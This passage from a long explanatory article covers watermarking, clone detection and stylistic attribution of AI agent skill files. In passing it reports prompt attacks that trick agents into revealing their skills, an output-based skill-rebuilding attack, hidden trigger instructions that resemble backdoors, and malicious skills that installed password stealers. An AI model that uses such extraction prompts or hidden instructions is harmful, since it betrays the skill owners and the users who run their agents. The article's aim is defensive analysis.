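| Stripping formatting and metadata from every answer | 92.4% | 62.4% | – |
| Editing by a model that knows the design | 87.9% | 76.4% | – |

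If one buyer leaked the skill, a Top-3 list contains at least two innocent people, so it is enough to start an investigation but not to support an accusation. The Top-1 results count the nearest code even if it fails the 2e + s check. After the full rewrite, the best guess was wrong in 16.3% of trials, but it is unclear how many of those wrong guesses the program would have rejected and how many would have become false accusations.

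The owner's mark often survived a complete rewrite, which would have largely removed a generation watermark in the original wording. *SkillCODER* puts this mark in what the instructions tell the agent to do, so a rewriter who keeps every instruction also keeps the mark. The recipient code is more fragile because it depends on particular words.

The result for the informed editor is less reassuring. The researchers gave the editor a general description of the method but none of the owner's secrets. However, they used a small model, Qwen3-8B, and told it to edit conservatively and keep any passage that ordinary users might need. A real thief could use a far more capable model and tell it to delete anything suspicious. The researchers also ran this test with only one model and one framework. The 87.9% and 76.4% are therefore probably close to the best Ana could hope for.

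Stripping the answers, by contrast, did more harm to the thief's product. It left the skill with only 64.9% of its original usefulness.

### Buyers who compare copies

Ben and Chloe can attack the code without knowing anything about the method. If they put their copies side by side, everything matches except the words that identify them. The researchers simulated this collusion by having Qwen3-8B compare two or three copies and either replace each difference with shared wording or delete it:

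| Colluding buyers | What they did with the differences | Owner verified | Buyer, Top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Shared wording | 96.2% | 74.8% |
| 2 | Deletion | 92.7% | 64.5% |
| 3 | Shared wording | 91.8% | 71.2% |
| 3 | Deletion | 86.4% | 62.9% |

The owner's mark holds up better because it is the same in every copy, so a comparison doesn't reveal it.

Ben and Chloe could defeat the buyer check completely by comparing their copies more carefully. Most pairs of codes in this set differ in 16 positions. If they delete the words at all 16, s is 16 and the program names nobody, even if every other word is intact. Ana would still have a useful lead, because the remaining 16 words fit Ben's and Chloe's codes perfectly and everyone else's less well.

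Three buyers who combine their copies could get an innocent buyer blamed. Wherever their copies differ, two have one word and the third has the other. If they always choose the word that appears in only one copy, the result carries the sum of their three codes, added bit by bit modulo 2. In a standard Hadamard code, that sum is always a fourth valid code. Ana has assigned fifty of the 64 codes, so if she assigned them at random, the fourth code would belong to an innocent buyer about three times in four. The program would then name that buyer with no mismatches.

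The researchers didn't test this attack, but they suggest replacing the Hadamard code with one designed to resist collusion, which cryptographers have worked on since the 1990s. Any seller who plans to act on a match should treat such a code as a requirement.

### The cost to honest buyers

A judge model rated the answers that agents gave with the original and marked skills. Marking lowered the average rating by 9.8 points out of 100 with the open-weight models and by about 13 points with GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The drop varied widely. In two of the frameworks, the average rating did not fall for Qwen3-1.7B but fell by 19.7 points for Qwen3-4B, with a 30-point drop on travel planning.

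A ten-point loss is a lot for a product that people pay for, and every buyer gets the weaker skill so that Ana can catch one who leaks it. Marking also gave the average SKILL.md 74% more words and made the whole package almost three times its original length. Agents have to process the added text. Standard readability scores also got worse, so the researchers claim only that the skill keeps its human-readable structure.

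They acknowledge several other limits. Short or loosely organised skills have few places to put the mark. Ana's original five-step version could hardly hold 32 coded words without becoming mostly watermark. The method covers the instructions but not the code in scripts such as totals.py. Owners would need older software-watermarking techniques for those. It also can't detect private use. If Ben passes the skill to a friend who runs it on a laptop, Ana has no service to query.

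### The recipient and the culprit

A successful test shows that a service uses one of Ana's marked copies, and may also show whose copy it was. It doesn't show whether M, N or a person wrote the text, because Ana could add the same mark to a skill she had written by hand or copied from somebody else.

Ben could also add his own owner watermark to Ana's skill and sell it to new customers, and his tests would correctly identify their copies as his. If Ana's mark survived in his version, she could point out that his copies contain both marks while hers contain only her own. Otherwise she would need the dated records and signatures discussed earlier.

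An innocent buyer's code could also end up in a leaked copy if an agent reveals the skill. *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* (2026) tested prompts that trick commercial agents into revealing the skills they use, and found that existing defences gave limited protection. If Ben legitimately runs Ana's skill in an assistant for his clients, a stranger could use such a prompt to make the assistant print it. The stolen text would carry Ben's code, so Ana's test would trace the leak to Ben.

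A thief can also avoid the mark by rebuilding a skill without ever seeing its text. *Daydreaming* (2026) describes an attack that gives a hosted skill ordinary tasks and builds a new skill from the results. With only the outputs of about 32 tasks per skill, the attack produced versions that recovered between 35.8% and 86.8% of the original skill's improvement. Ordinary tasks don't trigger Ana's completion note, so a skill rebuilt this way would probably contain neither her mark nor any buyer's code. *SkillCODER*'s tests didn't cover this attack.

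The same attack limits what Ana would gain by keeping the skill on her own server and selling access instead of copies. Many companies would refuse that arrangement anyway, because they want to inspect a skill before they use it. *LoRo-Mark* (2026) puts the owner's mark in an agent's behaviour rather than in a skill file. This method could suit someone who sells a complete agent, but Ana's buyers run her folder in their own agents.

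### Watermarks that resemble backdoors

Ana's dormant instruction makes the agent write something its user didn't ask for when a secret combination of phrases appears. A security engineer would call that a backdoor. Hers is harmless, but a buyer can't easily tell.

Registries also look for such instructions. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) recommends that marketplaces check SKILL.md for signs of prompt injection, meaning instructions planted to take control of an agent. According to *SkillProbe* (2026), ClawHub's scanner already uses a language model to look for explicit cases. ClawHub's audit page for one listing, *Cisco AI Skill Scanner*, shows "Hidden Instructions" and several kinds of trigger abuse among the patterns that NVIDIA's SkillSpector checks for.

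Anthropic's software directory policy, which its submission terms apply to skill folders, bans "hidden, obfuscated, or encoded instructions" and requires all guidance to be readable and clearly presented. *SkillCODER*'s sentences are readable, but it is harder to argue that they are clearly presented, because the public software instructs the model that writes them not to mention tracking, watermarking or buyers. Anthropic could reasonably reject a skill marked this way.

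It is unclear whether current scanners would notice Ana's mark. If a scanner flags her sentences, it also shows Ben which ones to delete. If it misses them, it would probably also miss a malicious instruction written in the same style. That is a good reason to improve the scanner, and the improved version could then flag Ana's sentences too.

Disclosure would help somewhat. Ana could state in the licence that every copy has a unique mark, and tell a registry's reviewers in confidence which sentences contain it. She could also leave out the dormant instructions and keep only the word choices. The skill would then have no trigger or secret output, and could be much shorter. Ana would need to see the leaked file to read the code, but this is probably the better choice for many sellers.

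### If the code named the author's account

If M's provider, rather than Ana, had inserted the code, and it identified the account that requested the first draft, all fifty buyers would have the same code. The code would link a leaked copy to Ana's account, but it couldn't show which buyer had leaked it. Tracing the copy to both the account and the buyer would require one code from the provider and another from Ana.

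The provider would also need a different kind of code. A Hadamard code has only twice as many sequences as positions, so a million accounts would require about half a million word choices. The multi-bit generation watermarks described earlier are far more compact. They also don't need dormant instructions, which a provider could hardly justify adding to its customers' work.

A provider's account code would be easier to lose than Ana's recipient codes. Ana adds her codes last, just before each sale, and wants them to survive. The account code would be in the draft from the start, so every later edit could damage it. An author who wanted to stay anonymous could also have another model rewrite the skill before anyone else saw it.

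Mistakes would also be harder to correct. If Ana wrongly accuses Chloe, Chloe can produce her own copy, and Ana can check its code against her sales records. But a customer wrongly named by a provider may never have seen the skill, and would have to rely on the provider's logs to prove their innocence.

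## Detecting that one skill derives from another

Chloe's version of the invoice skill lacks most of the evidence described so far because model N replaced every sentence. Ana can still compare the two skills to see whether Chloe's looks like a reworked copy or something any accountant might have written.

### Derivation and shared purpose

One skill derives from another if it reuses the earlier skill's text, code or procedure. Doing the same job isn't enough. Suppose Ana writes a skill for checking invoices, Chloe adapts it, and David writes his own without seeing Ana's. Ana's and David's skills will both mention suppliers and purchase orders and compare totals, because the job requires it. A useful test has to rely on features that Chloe's version shares with Ana's but not with David's.

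Software researchers have worked on the same problem for programs. According to *Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks* (2026), Tamada and colleagues introduced the software birthmark, a set of characteristic features that an investigator can extract from a finished program without anyone having planted them. For two programs P and Q, the investigator uses a function B to extract each program's features, then compares B(P) with B(Q).

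A good birthmark needs resilience, meaning that an edited copy still looks similar, and credibility, meaning that independently written programs look different. These goals conflict because features general enough to survive Chloe's rewrite are also more likely to appear in David's skill. *Project-wise Comparison of Software Birthmarks Using Weighted Partial Similarity* (2026) warns that small or generic modules can resemble each other by chance, and a five-step invoice skill is both.

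*SkillTrace* applies the idea to skills. It counts a skill as a likely derivative if the skill preserves at least one concrete feature of an earlier one, beyond the similarity expected between skills written independently for the same task.

### Wording, code and procedure

SkillTrace compares three things separately and calls them traces. For the wording trace, it collects the distinct words in each skill's header, instructions and reference files, and drops common words and standard headings. It then calculates

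s = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|,

where X and Y are the two sets of words. This is the share of all the words used in either skill that appear in both, known as Jaccard similarity. Two skills with 200 distinct words between them and 40 in common score 0.2.

The code trace applies the same formula to the contents of scripts, commands and calls to other software. If either skill has too little code, SkillTrace leaves this trace out instead of scoring it zero, since missing code isn't evidence that the skills are unrelated.

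The third trace, operating procedure, is the most original. When a skill enters the system, a language model reads it once and converts it into a graph of steps, which the paper calls operational blocks. Each block has five fields. For part of Ana's skill, they might be:

| Action | Acts on | Tool | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Purchase order | Record search | Invoice number | Matching order |
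| Calculate | Invoice lines | Script | Invoice | Total |
| Compare | Totals | None | Total and order | List of differences |
| Check | Invoice number | Record search | Past invoices | Hold or continue |

The full graph is

G = (B, A, P, R),

where B is the set of blocks, A describes what makes an agent start the skill, P gives the order of the blocks with any branches and fallbacks, and R links each block to the tools and files it uses. The model has to choose actions and roles from fixed lists. It also removes file names, function names and example values where it can, because a copier can change those easily. Ana's 2 percent tolerance would probably disappear from the graph, but her check for repeated invoice numbers would remain as a block.

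To compare two graphs, a program scores the similarity of each part and adds them up:

s = 0.30 × blocks + 0.10 × activation + 0.40 × procedure + 0.20 × resources.

Activation counts least because skills for the same job tend to start in the same circumstances. The program looks for the best one-to-one matching between blocks, so a step can still match after being moved. If Chloe's version scored 0.9, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7 against Ana's on the four parts, the total would be 0.83. David's might score 0.5, 1.0, 0.2 and 0.3, for a total of 0.39.

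### Setting the thresholds

Interpreting those totals requires knowing what independent skills usually score. The researchers therefore collected pairs of real skills that do the same job but appear to have separate origins. They excluded pairs with the same owner and pairs that shared only a template, and required more than one model to agree that the two skills were independent. They then set a threshold for each trace that 5% of these pairs exceeded.

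The thresholds are surprisingly low, at 0.172 for wording, 0.139 for code and 0.406 for procedure. Sharing 40 words out of 200 is enough to raise suspicion, and David's 0.39 is just below the procedure threshold.

SkillTrace divides each score by its threshold and keeps the largest result:

score = max(wording / 0.172, code / 0.139, procedure / 0.406).

It flags the pair if the score is at least 1. These are the average similarities for skills that a model had rewritten completely, as N did for Chloe:

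| Trace | Average similarity | Threshold | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.149 | 0.172 | 0.87 |
| Code | 0.169 | 0.139 | 1.22 |
| Procedure | 0.681 | 0.406 | 1.68 |

A pair with exactly these similarities would score 1.68, and SkillTrace would flag it because of its procedure. The ratio for code is also above 1, but this is misleading because only 24% of the rewritten pairs with enough code passed the code threshold. A minority whose code survived must have raised the average. On procedure, 73% passed.

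With the largest ratio, one strong trace is enough to flag a skill as derived, even if the copier has rewritten everything else. This method caught 88.3% of derived skills, and 91.4% of its flags were correct. The researchers also tried averaging the ratios, which caught only 74.4% of derived skills, but 97.3% of its flags were correct. The largest ratio is a sensible choice for deciding which pairs a person should look at, but Ana would do better to use the average before accusing anybody.

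### Results by type of edit

The benchmark has 820 derived pairs, based on 100 public skills, and 751 control pairs. Some derived skills are real forks and republished versions. Public records of copying are sparse, so the researchers produced others with controlled edits, many made by language models.

SkillTrace's AUROC was 0.938, which is the chance that a randomly chosen derived pair scores higher than a randomly chosen control. Its F1, which combines precision and recall, was 0.898. The researchers compared it with a simpler method from *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems* (Kim, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). That method treats each package as a single text, and it had an AUROC of 0.841 and an F1 of 0.783.

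The gap depends heavily on what the copier did:

| Edit | SkillTrace | Whole-package word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| New name and other metadata | 100% | 100% |
| Reorganised files and sections | 100% | 100% |
| Ported to another format | 72% | 45% |
| Forked and adapted for another registry | 86% | 48% |
| Full rewrite by a model | 78% | 32% |
| Code kept, documentation rewritten | 100% | 92% |
| Code restructured, documentation kept | 100% | 100% |
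| Documentation kept, code replaced | 98% | 74% |

Either method would catch Ben, who changed one word. Chloe's rewrite is the kind of case that justifies SkillTrace's added complexity. The comparison is slightly unfair to whole-package overlap, though, because SkillTrace wrongly flagged 10% to 12% of the controls, while overlap flagged 5% to 7%. Most of SkillTrace's advantage on full rewrites still seems real, since the procedure trace alone caught 73% of them while flagging 5% to 10% of the controls.

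The 10% comes from the same independent pairs that the researchers used to set the thresholds. The 12% comes from a second group, called clean-room controls. In a traditional clean room, people who have never seen a product write a replacement from a description of what it does. Here, a model wrote a new skill from information about the task, without access to the original's instructions. None of these skills passed the code threshold, but 10% passed the procedure threshold. Some jobs evidently have an obvious order of steps, so Ana can infer very little from a match on those steps.

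The tests also didn't include anyone trying to evade the detector. If Chloe knew how SkillTrace worked, she could ask N to merge some steps, reorder others and add a few harmless ones. The researchers argue that rewriting all three traces takes nearly as much work as building a new skill, but that argument is weaker now that a model can do the rewriting.

### Searching a whole registry

The researchers also looked for reuse among 36,446 public skills from SkillHub and ClawHub. These skills form

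36,446 × 36,445 / 2,

or about 660 million, pairs. If SkillTrace wrongly flagged 10% of them, it would produce 66 million false flags. A reviewer who checked one a minute, working full time, would need about 550 years.

The true number would be lower, because the 10% rate applies to skills that do the same job, and most pairs in a registry don't. But even if only one pair in a hundred did, SkillTrace would wrongly flag about 660,000 pairs. Comparing every pair would also take one processor around two years, at about a tenth of a second per pair.

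The researchers therefore narrowed the search first. They indexed the words and code in every skill and kept only the pairs that shared enough of either to have a realistic chance of passing a stricter threshold. This left 204,386 pairs, about one in 3,250, which they then scored exactly. In 43,581 pairs, both whole-package similarity and similarity in wording or code indicated likely reuse. Another 3,030 pairs stood out only on wording or code, often because somebody had reused part of a skill.

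They reasonably left procedure out of this first search, because unrelated skills for tasks such as converting documents can have nearly the same graph. But procedure is also the trace that best detects full rewrites. In the benchmark, wording alone detected 31% of them, and code alone detected 24% of those with enough code. The 78% detection rate therefore applies when Ana already suspects Chloe's version and compares it with her own. If nobody suspects it, a registry-wide search would probably miss it, unless N left totals.py unchanged.

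As a check, the researchers reviewed 100 flagged pairs and 100 low-priority pairs without knowing which were which. They report that the flagged pairs consistently contained reused material and the low-priority pairs overwhelmingly didn't, but they give no exact counts. In a separate search around the 50 most popular skills on SkillHub, 49 had at least one likely derivative, and one self-improvement skill had 41.

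### How common copying is

Other researchers have counted similar skills without trying to establish where each came from. Their results vary enormously:

| Collection | What counted as a match | Share of skills |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub, 3.8 million files | Identical bytes | 50.5% |
| SkillsMP, 137,470 skills | Identical bytes | 14.6% |
| SkillsMP, same skills | Similar header, prose or code | 66.8% |
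| GitHub, 90,052 skills | Mostly the same five-word sequences | 26.9% |
| ClawHub, 11,389 skills | Mostly the same five-word sequences | 5.4% |
| ClawHub archive, 47,094 skills | Nearly identical meaning scores | 9.6% |

The first row comes from Destefanis and colleagues, who count every copy saved in a public repository. The first two rows count only surplus copies, while the others count every skill that has a match.

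The SkillsMP figures come from *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The paper's detector compares the header, prose and code of each SKILL.md separately and combines the results with weights learned from labelled examples. It found 1.06 million similar pairs, 95.3% of them skills by different authors. On a benchmark of 300 pairs, it detected all the lightly and moderately edited copies and 81% of the hardest group, which included full rewrites and skills stripped of their code. That is close to SkillTrace's rate for full rewrites, although the two tests used different skills.

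The registry figures are less certain. At the strict setting used to produce them, the detector's precision was about 98% on the benchmark, but half of the benchmark's pairs were clones. On SkillsMP, the detector scored about 5 billion pairs and flagged one in 4,700. A false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would make nearly half of those flags wrong, and the benchmark's 150 unrelated pairs are too few to measure a rate that low.

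Zhu and colleagues also estimate that only 56,043 of the 137,470 skills are distinct, an inflation of 2.45 times. They grouped skills connected by a chain of similar pairs and counted each group as one skill. One group contains 61,651 skills, which can't plausibly all be versions of a single skill, and it accounts for about three-quarters of the supposed redundancy. Without that group, the inflation is only about 1.35 times. The researchers call the inflation ratio the figure most sensitive to the threshold.

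Kim and colleagues checked similar pairs by hand, which makes their study smaller but easier to interpret. They compared source code in 1,353 skill repositories and 7,508 repositories of MCP servers, programs that connect agents to outside tools and data. One of their similarity measures was ssdeep, a fuzzy digest that changes only slightly when a file changes slightly. They excluded pairs by the same developer and inspected up to 20 pairs from each range of similarity. In the highest ssdeep range, 17 of 20 MCP pairs and 15 of 20 skill pairs were true clones. In the next range down, 9 of 20 MCP pairs and 8 of 20 skill pairs were true clones.

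The study concludes that tool cloning is "pervasive", but its evidence is weaker for skills than for MCP servers. Only 94 pairs of skill repositories, involving 36 of the 1,353 repositories, reached the top ssdeep range. The study looked at code in whole repositories, so it could easily miss skill instructions that someone had copied into a larger project.

### The "nearly seven thousand" clones on ClawHub

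Near the top of *I read 47,094 ClawHub skills so your agent doesn't have to*, gonzoml writes that almost seven thousand skills are exact text clones, but the detailed results in the same post give 6,811 pairs, covering 4,501 distinct skills. Pairs can outnumber skills because each copy is paired with every other copy, so a template that 57 people have republished can produce 1,596 pairs.

The matches also aren't strictly exact, because the analysis converted text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning and counted pairs with a similarity of at least 0.999. The reported median skill length is 55 tokens, which suggests that the analysis compared short descriptions instead of full instructions. Two skills with the same description could still work differently.

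Even so, the examples are good evidence of copying. The template with 57 copies, each published by a different author, is a "self-improving agent", which fits SkillTrace's finding about self-improvement skills. In another group, one author uploaded the same cryptocurrency fee tracker 16 times with random letters added to its name.

Lowering the similarity threshold for this kind of comparison quickly makes the results unreliable. *SkillCenter* (2026), which describes a library of 216,938 skills, tested seven models that convert text into numbers for such comparisons. At a similarity of 0.9, the share of skills flagged as near-duplicates ranged from 49% to 93%, depending on the model. When the researchers read some of the matches, they found different skills about related topics. They therefore relied on shared five-word sequences, which miss paraphrases but produce matches that a reader can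 check.

A shared name is even weaker evidence, because two people can easily choose "code-review" independently. In a study of Claude skills on a marketplace, Ling, Zhong and Huang (2026) found that 46.3% of listings had the same name as another listing, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

### Which came first

All of the similarity formulas would give the same result if Ana's and Chloe's skills swapped places. A match therefore can't show who copied whom, and establishing that requires dates from the registry or code history. These dates can mislead because forks and mirrors bring older history with them, so Seddik never dates a repository's copy of a skill earlier than the repository itself.

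A copier sometimes leaves the original author's name in the skill, which is a more direct clue. Zhu and colleagues describe a skill for testing whether a website lets users open other people's records. The copier had moved all 26 blocks of code out of SKILL.md and replaced the instructions with links to 24 smaller skills, but had left the original author's name in the header. GitHub's fork record confirmed the connection between the two versions.

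The two skills might also have a common source. *SkillCenter* found identical skills whose whole body was one instruction to follow another file, which a software framework had generated. If Ana and David start from the same template, either skill can look like a copy of the other. The same could happen if they both ask M for a skill that checks invoices and M gives them similar drafts. It is unclear how often this happens. SkillTrace's clean-room controls compare a model's new skill with a published one, so they don't measure how similar two drafts from one model would be.

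### Permission, intent and the original author

Copying may be legal, as it is under ClawHub's licence. Under a stricter licence, Ana would also need to show that the copier had reused something the law protects. Copyright generally covers wording and code more readily than methods, so SkillTrace's procedure trace, her best evidence against Chloe, could be the least useful part of a legal claim.

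A dispute over the Python library chardet shows that low similarity doesn't settle whether one work derives from another either. Mark Pilgrim wrote chardet and released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a licence that requires modified versions to keep its terms. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) reports that the library's maintainer, Dan Blanchard, released version 7.0.0 under the more permissive MIT licence in March 2026. Blanchard had rewritten the library with Claude. The new version kept the old name and public interface, according to the release note that Willison quotes.

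Meeker reports in *The Chardet Controversy* that Blanchard's plagiarism check found less than 1.3% structural similarity between the chardet rewrite and any earlier release. Pilgrim replied that a complete rewrite was irrelevant because the people behind it had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code". In *chardet rewrite controversy*, Blanchard acknowledges that Claude already knew chardet and provides transcripts for every time it touched the old code. Willison (2026) later quoted Richard Fontana, a co-author of the LGPL's third version, who saw no basis so far for requiring the rewrite to use the LGPL and noted that nobody had identified protected material that survived from the earlier versions.

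Both sides could accept the 1.3% figure and still disagree, because Pilgrim objected to what the rewriters had seen. For a skill, only records such as N's logs could show what the rewriter had seen.

A match also can't show the copier's intent. Zhu and colleagues identified 22 skills that installed password-stealing software as part of an attack called ClawHavoc. Their detector linked these to other skills with scores of 0.94 to 0.96, but most of the others contained only the harmless instructions that the attackers had reused. Removing every close match would have punished the people whose work the attackers copied.

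Even the oldest match in a registry may not be the original. If Ana had kept her skill private and Ben had published his copy, a search starting from Chloe's version would end at Ben's. If Ana had published hers too, the search could lead to her file, but comparing the versions couldn't separate the steps she added from the sentences M wrote.

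## Writing style as evidence of the model or person

Comparing Chloe's skill with Ana's can show that one derives from the other, but it can't identify model N, which wrote Chloe's sentences. N's output may have no watermark, and only N's provider can search N's logs. The wording may still help identify N, because models, like people, have habits of phrasing, punctuation and layout. Stylistic attribution means identifying an author from such habits, and it needs no watermark.

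Identifying authors by their writing style is a much older idea than language models. In 1964, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace attributed twelve disputed *Federalist* papers to James Madison by counting common words such as "upon", which Alexander Hamilton used far more often. They had two main candidates and plenty of writing by each. The newest language models can identify an author without a short list of candidates or a large sample of each candidate's writing.

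### One text and one prompt

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) gave leading models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, no list of candidates and no writing samples to compare. Each model had to list the features it noticed, quote a passage for each, state which author the feature pointed to and how strongly, and explain what decided its answer. It then gave a name and a confidence between 0 and 1.

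For AI-written text, the researchers had 34 models from 11 companies write short stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Five models then tried to name the source:

| Model acting as judge | Right company (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI texts) | Right company (eight others' texts) | Exact model (all texts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
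| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The three best judges almost never missed a text from the big three companies, but they rarely named the exact model and usually chose an older one from the same company. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of texts from the three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. This is probably because a judge can learn a model's habits only from text that existed before the judge's training ended. If M was new when Ana used it, this method could at best lead her to M's company.

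The judges repeatedly associated GPT with hedged claims, aphorisms and curly quotation marks; Claude with dry wit, quiet endings and spaces around dashes; and Gemini with stacked adjectives, clichés and a mixture of curly and straight quotation marks. Ben could remove the punctuation habits with a search-and-replace.

### Measuring how predictable a text is

*Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee et al., 2026) measures style instead of asking a model to describe it. Its method, ATLAS, estimates how predictable a text would be if each family of models had written it. ATLAS trains five sets of extra weights for a small open-weight model, one each on texts by GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. With the Claude weights attached, for example, the model predicts the next token Claude would probably write.

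If we multiply the probabilities of all the tokens under each set of weights and pick the family with the highest result, one odd token can outweigh all the others. Suppose an instruction has ten tokens. The Claude weights make nine of them twice as likely as the GPT weights do, but the GPT weights make the tenth, perhaps an unusual product name, 10,000 times as likely. We would then pick GPT, because 10,000 is more than 2⁹, or 512.

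ATLAS limits the influence of each token. For family k, the score of a token is

rₖ = ∏ⱼ min(pₖ / pⱼ, 1),

where pₖ is the token's probability under family k's weights and the product covers every rival family j. With only Claude and GPT in the running, Claude scores 1 on nine tokens and almost 0 on the tenth, for an average of 0.9. GPT scores 0.5 on nine and 1 on the tenth, for an average of 0.55, so ATLAS picks Claude. (The full method also averages in some gentler versions of the same ratio.)

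ATLAS was trained on one version from each model family, such as Claude Opus 4.6, and on four kinds of text: news, encyclopedia articles, research abstracts and product reviews. It was then tested on later versions and on patent abstracts and forum questions. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| What was new in the test | ATLAS | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 99.7% | 99.6% |
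| Kind of text | 98.0% | 95.3% |
| Model version | 84.3% | 72.0% |
| Both | 74.3% | 65.3% |

New model versions lowered performance much more than new kinds of text did, so an attribution tool for skills would need retraining whenever companies release new models. Retraining needn't take much data, since ATLAS still reached 80.1% on new versions with only 1,000 training texts per family.

The errors behind the 74.3% overall accuracy were also uneven across model families. When both the version and the kind of text were new, ATLAS attributed 52.5% of Gemini's texts and 24.2% of GPT's to Claude, while correctly attributing more than 92% of Claude's own. In a collection with equal numbers of texts from these three families, an answer of "Claude" would therefore be right only about 55% of the time, which matters more to an investigator than the overall accuracy.

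### Models that write like other models

Distillation makes style harder to interpret, because a student model can pick up its teacher's writing habits. Ko and colleagues tested six models whose developers had disclosed their teacher models. ATLAS matched each one to the right teacher, attributing between 63% and 94% of its texts to the teacher's family. It identified two models distilled from GPT as GPT, even though they were built on different base models.

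The same effect can mislead anyone trying to identify which model wrote a text. The three best judges in Desai and colleagues' tests attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 to Claude, and did the same with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. If N were Kimi K3, Chloe's skill would seem to come from Anthropic, but Anthropic would find no record of it in its logs.

A judge might also answer "Claude" because it doesn't recognise the writer and falls back on a familiar name. Desai and colleagues think this explains most of the other open-weight texts that judges attributed to Claude, because the judges cited few of Claude's distinctive habits in them. By contrast, the judges found Claude's dry wit in Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 much more often than in earlier Kimi and GLM models. This fits Anthropic's accusation that Moonshot had collected Claude's answers on a large scale, but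 a similar style alone doesn't prove it.

The result also depends on which answers a tool can give. A version of ATLAS that could answer only GPT, Claude or Gemini labelled 85% of the texts by Kimi K2.6 as Claude. This meant only that the texts were closer to Claude than to GPT or Gemini. Fable 5.2, which could give any answer, correctly named Moonshot for 77% of the Kimi K2.6 texts it was given. A usable tool would need "none of these" as a possible answer. Ko and colleagues take a step towards this by also counting the texts that no family's weights predict better than the plain base model does. These made up 68% and 75% of the texts from two models with no reported link to the three families.

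### Attributing the scripts

A skill may also contain code such as Ana's totals.py, and models have coding habits too. In *Code Fingerprints*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen solve the same 2,869 programming problems in four languages. Claude tended to use longer variable names, for example, and ChatGPT wrote the fewest comments.

Two scripts that add up invoices will look alike whoever wrote them, so the researchers tried to remove what comes from the task. Their program converts each solution into a list of numbers, h. It learns to estimate the part shared by solutions to the same problem, c, and classifies only the remainder, h − c. On Java code, c alone identified the right model 24.9% of the time, no better than guessing among four, so it contained almost no information about which model wrote the code. However, subtracting c raised accuracy only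 from 92.7% to 93.2%.

Across all four languages, the method was right for 92.7% of solutions without comments and 98.4% of those with comments. The higher accuracy with comments is encouraging for skills, which are full of explanatory prose. Accuracy was lowest for Python, the language of totals.py, at 85.3% without comments. It fell to 69.7% when the training data contained no Python.

*AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) is a much harder test, with 77 models from 11 families and code from many sources. Classifiers had to attribute each piece of code to one of the families or to a human. The best had an average F1 of 32.8 out of 100, compared with 5.7 for random guessing. It recognised 81% of OpenAI's code, which came from only two closely related models, but 7% of DeepSeek's. It often mistook code by Gemini for code by Gemma, Google's open-weight family, which would at least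 lead an investigator to the right company.

Orel and colleagues' collection resembles a public registry more closely than a collection of four models' solutions to the same puzzles does. The average F1 across their classifiers was about 15 for models in the training data and 5 for new models from the same families. They used standard classifiers that read only the first 512 tokens, though, and weren't trying for the best possible score.

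### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A judge can also score well by relying on a crude clue such as length. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Barkhordar and Thapa asked models which of two short Python solutions they had written, or which one a named model had written. When looking for their own work, models mostly picked the longer solution. As a result, models that write long code seemed to recognise their own work, while models that write short code scored below chance.

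In one test, GPT-5.3-Codex saw pairs of solutions, one by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by a Gemini model, and had to pick the one by Opus. It was right 7.8% of the time, where chance would give 50%, so it could evidently tell the two styles apart but matched them to the wrong models. A judge might well expect Claude to write docstrings (explanatory notes in the code), because Claude Haiku 4.5 puts one in 98% of its solutions, but Opus 4.6 wrote one in only 7 of 257.

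Barkhordar and Thapa then removed comments, docstrings and type labels, and replaced local variable names with neutral ones. The code still worked, but ten of the twelve results they rechecked were now close to chance, including some that had been well below it. A simple trained classifier could still separate GPT-5's code from other models' 93% to 96% of the time, so the code still carried signs of its author that the judges weren't using.

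Most of these judges were small or older models, and Fable 5.2's results on prose are far better. But the problem with crude clues applies to any judge. An early version of Barkhordar and Thapa's prompt listed the authors' names in the same order as the solutions, and most judges scored 86% to 99% from the order alone.

### Would it work on skills?

These five studies used stories, news, reviews, forum posts and programming solutions, but no skill files. Results on skill files are likely to be worse, for several reasons.

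Skills can be very short. Ana's five steps contain 35 words, while the texts Ko and colleagues used had 90 to 220. Ko and colleagues also told the models to write continuous prose without headings, lists or Markdown, which make up most of a typical SKILL.md. Few of the habits that identified Claude and Gemini could appear in Ana's file, because a numbered list of checks has no room for dry wit or a quiet ending. Layout might provide new clues, such as how a model uses bold type or divides a task into steps, but tests on essays can't show whether it does.

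Templates could make the model even harder to identify. If Ana had asked GPT to follow Anthropic's skill-creator, the result might have been structured like a Claude skill but worded like a GPT one. A skill may also mention Claude because it runs in Claude Code, and a careless judge could take the name as evidence that Claude wrote it. Human edits add another difficulty. On a separate set of news articles, ATLAS was right about only 42% of the texts in which a model had revised or continued human writing.

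Publication dates from a registry would help a little by narrowing the list of possible models before anyone looks at the style. A model released in November 2026 can't have written a skill published that March. Attribution to a company will probably work on long, unedited skills drafted by one of the big three companies' models, and will probably fail on skills as short as Ana's.

A fairly cheap experiment could settle the question:

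1. Take 500 tasks from the descriptions of real skills. Have two models from each of six companies write a skill for every task, so that the subject gives no clue to the author.
2. Have each model do this once from a plain request and once with skill-creator, to measure the effect of the template.
3. Pay specialists to write some of the skills by hand, as controls.
4. Replace the names of models and products with neutral labels, so that a judge can't simply read the answer.
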